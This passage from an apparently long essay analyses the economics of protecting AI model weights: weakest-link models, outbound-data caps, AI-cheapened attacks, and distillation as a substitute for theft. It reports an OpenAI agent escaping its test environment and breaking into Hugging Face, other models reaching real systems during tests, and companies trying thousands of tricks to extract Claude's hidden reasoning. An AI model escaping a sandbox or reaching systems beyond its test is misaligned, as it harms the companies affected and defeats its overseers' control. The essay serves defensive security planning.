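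| $7 million | $11 million | $2 million | $9 million |
| $10 million | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |

Suppose the control costs $9 million. A developer with a budget of $9 million should not buy it, because separate hardening would raise the cost of theft to about $6.3 million and the control would raise it to only $5 million. With $17 million, the developer should buy the control, because separate hardening would raise the cost of theft to $9 million, while the control plus $8 million of hardening would raise it to $10 million. A developer that plans one year's budget at a time could reject the control every year and end up with less security for its money.

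Once all four paths cost $10 million, another control that covers only A, B and C adds nothing by itself, because the thief can take D. It becomes useful if the developer also hardens D.

A shared control can itself be a common cause of failure. If a thief can disable this one for $1 million, paths A, B and C cost $7 million (the original $6 million plus $1 million) instead of $10 million. The control can't add more to the cost of theft than it costs to disable, however strong it is when it works.

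### Where the paths meet

Research on attack graphs leads to a similar rule. An attack graph maps the assets in a system, with a link wherever an attacker who controls one asset can then attack another. Different paths can share a link, and a defence on that link covers all of them.

In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020), Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues modeled an attacker who takes the path with the best chance of success. In their simplest version, spending x on a link reduces the chance of getting across it to e^(−x), so a path's chance of success depends on the total spent along it. They proved that an optimal strategy for the defender is to divide the whole budget equally among the links of the smallest cut, which is the smallest set of links whose removal would separate the attacker from the target.

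One of their examples has a single link at the entrance, then two parallel branches, then a single link to the target. If the defender has two units to spend, putting both on either single link leaves the attacker a 14% chance of success, while putting one on each branch leaves a 37% chance, because the attacker passes through only one branch.

If the smallest cut has N links, there are N paths that share no link. No matter how the defender divides a budget of B, at least one of those paths gets B/N or less. Spending B/N on each link of the smallest cut gives every path at least that much, so no other plan can beat it.

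This assumes that all paths are equally easy at the start and that a dollar works equally well everywhere. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023) found in *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* that when returns differ between assets, the best plan may spread money over assets deep inside the system. In the two-branch example, protecting the shared link is better only if a dollar there does more than half as much as a dollar on a branch. With ten branches, the threshold is a tenth.

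People seem to have trouble finding where extra defence helps. In *MORSHED* (2020), Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues gave 145 students 24 units of defence to place on small attack graphs, with ten rounds on each graph and a cash bonus for a successful defence. In one graph, every path ended with the same link, and the best plan was to put all 24 units there. Only 27% of the students did so. In another, the best plan was to put nothing on a crossover link, but 71% of the students put something there. Practice helped slightly, with the average number of units on the shared link rising by about one over the ten rounds.

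The researchers suggest two reasons. Many people like to spend a little on every option, as some savers do with investment funds. People also tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, which makes the first unit spent on an undefended link look more useful than it is. In the earlier example with two branches, a defender with a fairly strong form of this bias would put a third of the budget on the branches and waste half of that third, because the attacker uses only one branch.

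The participants were students, not security managers, but the researchers cite a review in which 9 of 13 comparisons found no difference between students' and professionals' behaviour. A stronger reason for caution is that the students could see the whole graph. Someone who isn't sure where the paths meet has a better reason to spread the money.

### Limiting what can leave

A thief after model weights might get in with a stolen password, a software flaw or a supplier's tampered update, but in every case still has to get a very large file out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that the file can leave a data centre in only two ways, physically or over its internet connection.

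Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a lab's network that are each housed in a single building. Hardware at the boundary would limit how much data can flow out. They intend the limit to prevent theft over the network "even if other security measures fail", so it must not fail for the same reasons they do. A limit that an administrator can raise from an ordinary office computer would not meet that standard, because a thief with the administrator's password could raise it too.

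If the weights fill one terabyte and the cap allows five gigabytes out a day, moving them takes at least 200 days. The cap has to apply to all the servers combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, and together could leak all of them before anyone reacts. A leak that takes days or weeks gives the lab's security staff a chance to stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

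The same paper also proposes slowing the thief by checking whether each response is one the model would really have produced. In its tests, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. The estimated time to steal a one-terabyte model rose from about a day to more than 200 days. This check is different enough from a cap for both to be useful layers on the same path, because the check examines the data while the cap counts it.

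Neither stops a technician from carrying a drive out, and neither protects a backup or a developer's copy kept outside the store. Thiergart and colleagues would also allow transfers larger than the cap if they are made on encrypted physical media, so the lab has to guard those media and their keys.

The limit on outbound data works only if the weights are much larger than anything the store needs to send out in normal use. It can also hinder research, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may rule out training one model across several distant sites. Compression weakens the limit because smaller files take less time to send. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that compression could cut the time needed to move weights out from months to days.

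In the four-path example, suppose A, B and C all end with the thief sending the weights over the network, while D involves bribing a technician to carry them out on a drive. Once the developer has hardened A and B to match C's $6 million, a cap on outbound data that adds $4 million to each of the three raises the cost of theft to $10 million. Because D also costs $10 million, tightening the cap further would add nothing until the developer also made it harder to carry a drive out of the building.

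## Spending without knowing which path is cheapest

The developer with four paths could spend its $20 million well because it knew what each path would cost a thief. A real developer has a list of suspected paths and rough guesses at their costs. In the iterated weakest link model, which Böhme and Moore first presented in 2009, a defender must spend with only such guesses and may get a chance to correct its mistakes.

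### Twenty-five threats

The defender owns an asset that faces n threats, and can block each one with a matching defence. It ranks the threats by how much it expects each attack to cost the attacker. It expects the cheapest attack to cost x₁ and each subsequent one to cost Δx more than the one before. The true costs differ from these estimates by random errors of typical size σ, so the threat ranked fourth may be cheaper than the one ranked third.

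In each round of the game, the defender chooses which defences to pay for. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest attack left open, if it is profitable. A successful attack takes part of the asset and shows the defender the weakest link. The defender can block that attack in the next round, and the attacker then moves on to the next cheapest.

Defences can get in one another's way, so Böhme and Moore add an extra cost for each pair that the defender runs together. If every defence costs c a round and every pair adds ρ, then k defences cost

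c × k + ρ × k(k − 1)/2

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of defences, so each defence costs more than the last. Diminishing returns follow from this, whereas Gordon and Loeb had to assume them.

When the defender knows the true costs (σ = 0), the number of defences it needs is

k* = (G − x₁)/Δx, rounded down, + 1

where G is what the attacker gains from a success.

In the worked example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns $50,000 a round. It faces 25 threats. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack takes $25,000. The formula gives 11 defences, including one against the eleventh threat, on which the attacker would only break even.

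The published returns fit a cost of $1,000 for each defence and $100 for each pair of defences, so 11 defences cost $16,500 a round. Stopping at ten would save $2,000 but still leave the attacker a way to take $25,000 every round, so the defender should buy all 11 or none. Buying all 11 prevents $25,000 of losses for $16,500, a return of 51.5%.

### Guessing once, or waiting to see

Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack.

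| Typical error in cost estimates | One-off defender: defences | Return | Reactive defender: defences at the start | Rounds with a successful attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| $1,000 | 12 | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| $4,000 | 0 | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| $8,000 | 0 | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With small errors, the one-off defender buys a twelfth defence as a safety margin, but with errors of $4,000 it gives up defending. Fourteen defences would cost $23,100 a round and still leave about a 36% chance that one of the other 11 threats was cheap enough to use. Counting the expected loss from that remaining risk, this would cost more than letting the attacker take $25,000 every round.

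The reactive defender buys fewer defences at the start because it can learn from an attack what it missed. The tenth defence, for example, adds $1,900 a round, or $47,500 over the 25 rounds of the game. A defender who leaves it out and turns out to need it loses $25,000 in the first round and then pays for the defence in the other 24, for a total of $70,600. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost unless the chance of needing that defence is above about 67%.

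A reactive defender who is slightly unsure of the costs has the highest return in the table, even though its spending and losses together come to about $16,900 a round, compared with $16,500 for one who knows the costs. The return is a percentage of security spending, and the unsure defender spends less while saving only slightly less.

Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be rational to under-invest at first, and that some breaches result from a sensible strategy rather than incompetence. They add that a moderately uncertain defender should buy more defences at the start if changing them later is expensive. They also note that the model counts only the defender's own losses, so a strategy that suits a company may still be bad for the public.

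### A loss that happens once

In *The Days Before Zero Day*, Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016) say that waiting makes sense only if the defender can respond after an attack, is unsure which threats the attacker can best exploit, and can change its defences cheaply. A successful attack must also not be catastrophic.

Bank card fraud meets these conditions fairly well, since a bank that loses money to copied cards still has its other customers and can block the method next year. Theft of model weights doesn't, because the thief still has the file after the path is closed.

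Suppose the loss is $60 million instead of $25,000. The tenth defence costs $47,500 over the whole game, so leaving it out makes sense only if the chance that a thief would use the gap is below 0.08%, rather than 67%.

The one-off defender's reason for giving up doesn't apply to a lab either, because that defender could never lose more than $25,000 in a round. Blocking all 25 threats would cost $55,000 a round, or about $1.4 million over the game, which is small compared with a serious chance of losing $60 million. In practice, a lab can't block every threat, because it faces more than 25 and doesn't know them all.

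The model also assumes that the defender notices each attack. A bank notices when money is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A lab could have its weights stolen through path A, never find out, and spend the following year hardening path C.

### Cheaper lessons

A lab can still learn from events in which it doesn't lose the weights, including failed attacks, attacks on other companies and attacks it stages itself.

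In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blogger lucavauda points out in *Failure got cheap* that one crucial step, from an isolated program to the machine running it, depended on two configuration mistakes, and that correcting either would have blocked that step. Hugging Face then replaced its credentials, limited what each one could access and improved its alerts. Any lab with similar systems could make the same changes before a break-in.

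A lab can learn only so much from near misses and attacks on other companies. Hugging Face's monitoring software connected the warning signs but rated them too low to wake the staff on call, and a lab learns as little from a near miss that nobody notices as from an undetected theft. Investigating can also be expensive. OpenAI's investigation used three million hours of processor time, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. An attack on another company shows a path that worked there, which may not be the cheapest path into this lab.

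To find out which path is cheapest, the lab has to test its own systems, usually with a red team, a group that attacks them as a real intruder would. Suppose the lab knows that its four paths would cost an attacker $1 million, $3 million, $6 million and $10 million, but not which is which. To be sure of raising the cost of theft to $3 million, it has to add $2 million to every path, for a total of $8 million. If a test identifies the $1 million path, the lab can add $2 million to that path alone, so the test is worth up to $6 million.

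A test that finds the weakest path can easily add more security than another control. With $7 million and no test, the developer's safest plan is to spread the money evenly, which makes theft cost the attacker $2.75 million. Another $1 million of hardening raises that to $3 million. If the extra $1 million pays for the test instead, the developer can put $3.25 million into the weakest path and $1.25 million into each of the other three. Theft then costs $4.25 million, an increase six times as large as the one from hardening.

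A second test that finds the $3 million path is worth up to another $6 million if the developer wants theft to cost an attacker at least $6 million, but nothing if the developer is aiming for only $3 million.

All this assumes that the testers are right. If they report path B as the cheapest and the developer hardens only that path, theft still costs $1 million. Red teams often stop at the first way in that works, and testers on a two-week contract will probably not try to bribe a technician.

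Knowing the true costs matters most to a defender who can't learn from losses. In *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags and Johnson propose measuring the value of information as the payoff it adds, divided by the payoff without it. They meant the measure for a network of many users, but it also works for Böhme and Moore's single defender. With errors of $4,000, full knowledge would raise the one-off defender's payoff by 34% and the reactive defender's by only about 10%. A lab is closer to the one-off defender, so it has more reason than a bank to pay for tests.

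Heitzenrater and colleagues added design reviews and security tests to the iterated weakest link model, both done before a company deploys its software. In their example, eight reviews and 24 tests cut the best number of starting defences from 11 to three. By their formula, fixing what the reviews and tests find makes each successive attack about $3,600 more expensive than the last, instead of $1,000, so only three attacks still cost less than the $25,000 each brings in. Three defences cost $3,300 a round, compared with $16,500 for 11.

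Most of that saving comes from repairing the flaws, since a defender who already knew all the costs but repaired nothing would still need 11 defences. The researchers assumed that every repair works and that the tenth test is as effective as the first. They based the shape of their curves on general beliefs about software engineering rather than data, so the fall from 11 to three is an illustration.

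### Cheaper attacks

AI models that can find flaws and write exploits change the attacker's costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe a criminal's decision with a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left obscure software alone. Carlini and colleagues argued that AI would lower the cost of an attack enough to make many small targets profitable.

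A thief after model weights has one victim, and the prize is the same whichever software the attack goes through, so the choice of path depends on how much each one costs to attack. A state could always afford to study a tool that only one lab uses, and cheap AI labour may bring that within a criminal gang's budget too.

In May 2025 the same researchers thought AI would do little for the most sophisticated attackers, because models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That view is now out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger controls than its earlier networks and no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)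 reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

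The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended network, and that model succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

The typical break-in cost $168, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND gives its lowest tier of attacker. But an amateur could not simply repeat it against a real lab. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $168 also covers only running the model. A thief would have to obtain an equally capable unrestricted model and risk being caught.

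The need for an unrestricted model may not hold attackers back for long. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so users can remove the safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that these models were six to ten months behind the leading ones in hacking ability. It later measured a smaller gap, though that was before the sharpest advances of 2026.

A modest fall in attack costs can make defence much more expensive. If every attack in Böhme and Moore's worked case became 10% cheaper, the defender would need 13 defences instead of 11, at $20,800 a round. If attacks became 20% cheaper, it would need 17, at $30,600. That is more than the $25,000 the defences would save, so this defender would stop defending itself. A lab with much more to lose would keep defending itself, but its bill would be 85% higher than before attacks became cheaper.

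AI also makes the attacker more likely to find the cheapest path. The AISI models found routes that the network's builders had not intended to leave, so a developer now has less reason to hope that path A will stay hidden.

### When failure costs $20

A control that protects a system only by making each attempt expensive gives less protection when attempts become cheap. By lucavauda's figures, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview needed about 1,000 runs to find a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total, or about $20 each, so an attacker with that budget could keep trying after hundreds of failures.

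Detection doesn't weaken in the same way. Suppose each attempt on a lab's network succeeds with probability p, and with probability d the lab notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + d)

If p is 0.1% and d is 1%, that is about 9%, whether an attempt costs $20 or $20,000. If the lab never notices anything, a patient attacker is certain to get in eventually.

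The agent that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, so the company had many chances to notice it. But the failures also hid the few actions that worked. Detection helps only once an attacker touches the lab's own systems, so it can't limit work done elsewhere, such as searching a copy of OpenBSD for flaws.

### The same models in the defender's hands

Defenders can buy the $168 test too. Specialists had spent months designing, reviewing and hardening the Zero Energy network, and the model still found a way through. If a test that identifies the weakest of four paths can be worth $6 million, running a model against their own network is clearly worth the money for defenders, even if it takes hundreds of runs and finds only some of the weak points. An AI lab is especially well placed to do this because it can use its newest model, without safeguards, before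 any outsider has access to it.

Software makers are already finding and fixing flaws at a record rate. The head of the NCSC said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The British government is also trying out leading AI models in its own cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

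So far the evidence doesn't settle which side gains more. In early November 2026 officials had not seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and said none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). That fits a fall in the cost of known paths better than the discovery of new ones.

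The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the break-in, for example, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart as an attack, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. With it, investigators found about four times as many stolen secrets as on their first pass.

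Testing with AI has its own dangers. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was undergoing a security test, and Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during such tests in the summer of 2026. A lab that tests its own network with an unrestricted model has to make sure the test doesn't open a new path to the weights.

Finding a flaw also doesn't help the defender until someone fixes it. An attacker needs only one working path and can use it the day they find it. A lab may first have to check that a repair won't interrupt a training run, or wait for a supplier to provide the repair. In the four-path example, a test that finds path A adds no security until the developer spends the $2 million on that path.

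### What stays expensive

AI has not made every technical attack cheap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". According to lucavauda, the broker Crowdfense was still offering up to $7 million for a complete set of exploits that takes over an iPhone. Prices like these can lag behind the technology, and GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the model Irregular tested, so a lab shouldn't rely on the hardest software staying out of attackers' reach.

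Physical limits are a safer investment. A hardware cap on outbound data slows a thief just as much when hacking is easy, unless AI finds a flaw in the device that enforces the cap. Guards and locked rooms are similar, because a language model can't carry a drive past them.

Suppose the developer has spent its $20 million, so all four paths cost an attacker $10 million, and only path D, bribing a technician, avoids the network. If AI halves the cost of the three network paths, theft costs $5 million. Bringing those paths back to $10 million takes another $15 million, assuming each dollar spent on a path adds a dollar to the attacker's cost. Until then, money spent guarding against bribery doesn't make theft any more expensive. The developer would do better with a control shared by the three network paths, preferably one that doesn't depend on attackers' labour being expensive.

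Path D may also become somewhat cheaper. Carlini and colleagues gave language models half a million e-mails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Without human help, a model found that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use. Running the cheapest suitable models over the whole collection cost $60 to $100. A spy with access to a lab's mail could use the same method to look for a technician with debts or a grudge. The technician would still want enough money to make up for the risk of prison, so AI lowers the cost of finding the right person much more than the size of the bribe.

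## When the attacker can settle for something other than the weights

Bribing a technician makes sense only if the attacker has no cheaper way to get a similar result. A rival company could instead train its own model on the answers of the lab's model, learn the lab's methods, hire its researchers, or wait for someone to publish a model nearly as good. Economists call the best of these alternatives the attacker's outside option. It limits how much an attacker will pay for the weights, and therefore how much security against theft is worth buying.

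### The most an attacker will pay

Let V be what the weights are worth to an attacker and K the cost of theft. The best alternative is worth Vₐ to the same attacker and costs Kₐ. Stealing is the better choice only if

V − K > Vₐ − Kₐ

or, rearranged,

K < V − (Vₐ − Kₐ)

The right-hand side is a cap. Once theft costs more than that, the attacker takes the alternative, and making theft still more expensive doesn't change what they end up with. If the alternative is as good as the weights, the cap is Kₐ, and the alternative works like a fifth path that weight security can't harden.

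Most alternatives are only partial substitutes. The attacker who would pay up to $12 million for the weights of the developer with four paths might instead train a model on the developer's answers. If that model were worth $7 million to the attacker and cost $2 million, the attacker would gain $5 million. Theft would then be the better option only if it cost less than $7 million. Raising the cost of theft to $7 million takes $11 million of hardening, compared with $28 million to raise it to $12 million. If the developer has already spent $20 million, the last $9 million made no difference to this attacker.

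The developer also gains less from preventing the theft when the attacker has a substitute. If a theft would cost the developer $60 million and competition from the substitute would cost it $50 million, spending $11 million to make the thief switch to imitation would save only $10 million.

The cap is even lower for an attacker who has already built the substitute. Stealing the weights would not recover the $2 million already spent, and would add only $5 million to what the attacker has.

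Making the substitute more expensive raises the cap on what the attacker will pay to steal the weights. If the developer raises the substitute's cost to $4 million, this attacker will pay up to $9 million for the weights. A developer that had stopped hardening at $7 million would again be exposed to theft, and would need to spend another $6 million to keep the attacker out.

### Training on another model's answers

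Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A company can also distill a competitor's model without permission, by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers. The company never accesses the weights, so guards and limits on outbound data don't stop it.

A student model is usually less capable than its teacher. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that distillation could bring a company close to the leading models' general abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It called its evidence patchy. In one set of results, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.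 Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and a company that wants strong reasoning in many settings probably still has to train its model by large-scale trial and error.

Distillation is therefore an option for organisations that can already train large models, but not for a gang that has a few rented servers and wants a finished product.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI complained to the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek the same month, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

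The numbers then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives these:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

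The companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

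Much of the effort went into extracting the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers, which Anthropic normally shows only in summary. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core" of their development strategy. They said it had made development significantly faster and cheaper, and that the Chinese government probably knew. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

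### Replies and outside assessments

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers in the US and everywhere else use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. Georgetown University's CSET translated a ministry statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, which CSET describes as the government's first direct response to the claim that Moonshot had distilled US models to build its latest model, Kimi K3. In it, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries.

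DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Some American companies also objected to the direction of the debate. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. These companies had their own interests, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Meta released an open model the following month and advertised its use of distillation.

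Anthropic is well placed to count exchanges in its own traffic, but outsiders can't check how it attributed them. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a US think tank that favours a firm response, labels the earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The agencies' account has at least one problem with dates. The agencies list DeepSeek as distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025.

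Even accurate counts of exchanges don't show how much the student models learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot used many of its own to answer customers' questions. But a company may not need many exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of data (a token is a word or part of one), and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

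Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch's combined index of AI abilities, against 163 for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best publicly available model at the time. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. But SCSP cautions that we can't tell from such scores how much is due to distillation and how much to Chinese engineering. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

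The evidence supports treating distillation as a serious substitute for theft, at least for well-equipped companies. The cap depends on what fraction of the weights' value a student model captures, and the evidence isn't strong enough to estimate that.

### Learning the methods

An attacker could also target the knowledge used to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such knowledge is valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

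In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against insights. They took 38 from RAND's earlier catalogue for weights and added six, including former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, and looking over someone's shoulder. A spy can memorize an idea but not a terabyte of weights. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

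A group of 20 experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. These ratings are judgements, not counts of real thefts. Three of the experts specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. Still, an amateur could plausibly overhear a careless researcher, whereas copying the weights from a guarded server takes much more skill.

A thief who steals the weights can run the model immediately, while one who steals an insight, such as a training method, needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build a model with it but can reuse it for every later model. For a large rival lab, a good method may be worth more than any single model. For a gang, it is worth only what a better-equipped buyer would pay. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because others discover them.

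Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a lab may reasonably protect its weights and insights at different levels. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. That makes sense against attackers who can't train a large model. But a well-equipped rival could settle for the insights, which are easier to steal, so some of the money spent on level 4 may only push the rival towards them.

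It makes less sense for a lab to guard its methods closely but not its weights, because the weights can reveal some of those methods.

Rivals can also work out methods lawfully. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a company that learned a method on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving.

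### Hiring the people who know

The simplest way to get know-how is to hire someone who has it. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. A competitor that matched this could hire ten of them for $3.5 million a year, well within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. Senior researchers, who know more, would cost far more to hire.

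Hiring is legal, so the employer avoids much of the risk that makes theft expensive. New employees aren't free to share their old employer's secrets, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they may not realise which parts of what they know are secret. Some take secrets deliberately. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a Chinese national, alleging that he had uploaded a large American technology company's confidential information and left to start his own firm.

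Researchers move between labs and carry useful knowledge in both directions, but how much they carry is hard to measure. Epoch AI doubts that copying of all kinds, including hiring, could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The richest labs can also outbid most others for staff, and Chinese labs offering the same salaries would be recruiting people who have mostly chosen to stay in the United States.

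A lab can make both hiring away its staff and spying on it less productive through compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. This is a shared control because it limits what a bribed, careless or departing employee can pass on. It also slows research, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects.

### Waiting for an open model

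An attacker without the chips or researchers to train a model can still download an open-weight one. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model privately and modify it, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. A stolen model would need hardware too, so the cost of hardware hardly affects the choice between stealing a model and downloading one.

Open models have become strong substitutes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on Arena's coding leaderboard. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Moonshot said K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

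If an attacker is willing to wait, the lag between closed and open models limits how much a theft is worth. Suppose a stolen model is worth $1 million a month until an equally good open one appears, and nothing extra after that. If the lag is eight months, the theft is worth at most $8 million, and the developer with four paths needs $14 million of hardening to prevent it. If the lag shrinks to four months, both figures fall to $4 million.

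One company's distillation can benefit attackers who could never distil a model themselves. If a company trains a student on a closed model and publishes the student's weights, a criminal can get some of the closed model's abilities by downloading the student.

### Who would still pay for the weights

None of these alternatives gives an attacker the whole model at once. Distillation and stolen methods require a training run. An open model may arrive months too late for a state that wants an advantage in a crisis, and it gives no lead over rivals, who can download it the same day.

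Stolen weights have another advantage for anyone who wants a model's most dangerous abilities, because the thief can remove the safeguards and keep everything else. A student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards either, but those safeguards can stop it from learning the abilities. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. The protection is incomplete, since Anthropic's research found that students can gain dangerous abilities even from exchanges that contain little about those abilities.

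A model is harder to imitate when the public can't access it. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. Yet Ruberry reports that by late September Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Restricting access had therefore not kept that ability from a competitor for long.

The cap can therefore be very different for different attackers. These figures are invented:

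| Attacker | Value of the weights | Best alternative | Value of the alternative | Its cost | Stops stealing when theft costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang that wants a hacking tool | $5 million | Open model | $4.5 million | none | $0.5 million |
| Rival AI company | $12 million | Distilled model | $7 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| State that wants an unreleased model now | $100 million | Open model | $10 million | none | $90 million |

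Even if the developer spends nothing on hardening, the cheapest of the four theft paths costs an attacker $1 million, so the gang won't try it. The developer would have to spend $11 million to stop the rival and $340 million to stop the state.

The most the state would pay for the weights would fall once the lab released the model, because companies in that country could then start distilling it and others could start catching up. If the released model gave the state an alternative worth $60 million for $5 million, the state would pay at most $45 million for the weights. A lab that can't afford the strongest protection for every model would therefore do better to concentrate that protection on the models it hasn't released.

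## Where more controls stop raising the cost of stealing model weights

A lab that wants the strongest protection for an unreleased model can choose from many controls. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts them by the attacker each one should stop, and most later work on the subject uses its five security levels. The levels help a lab decide what it needs, but they were not designed to show how much security additional spending would add.

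### From 38 vectors to five levels

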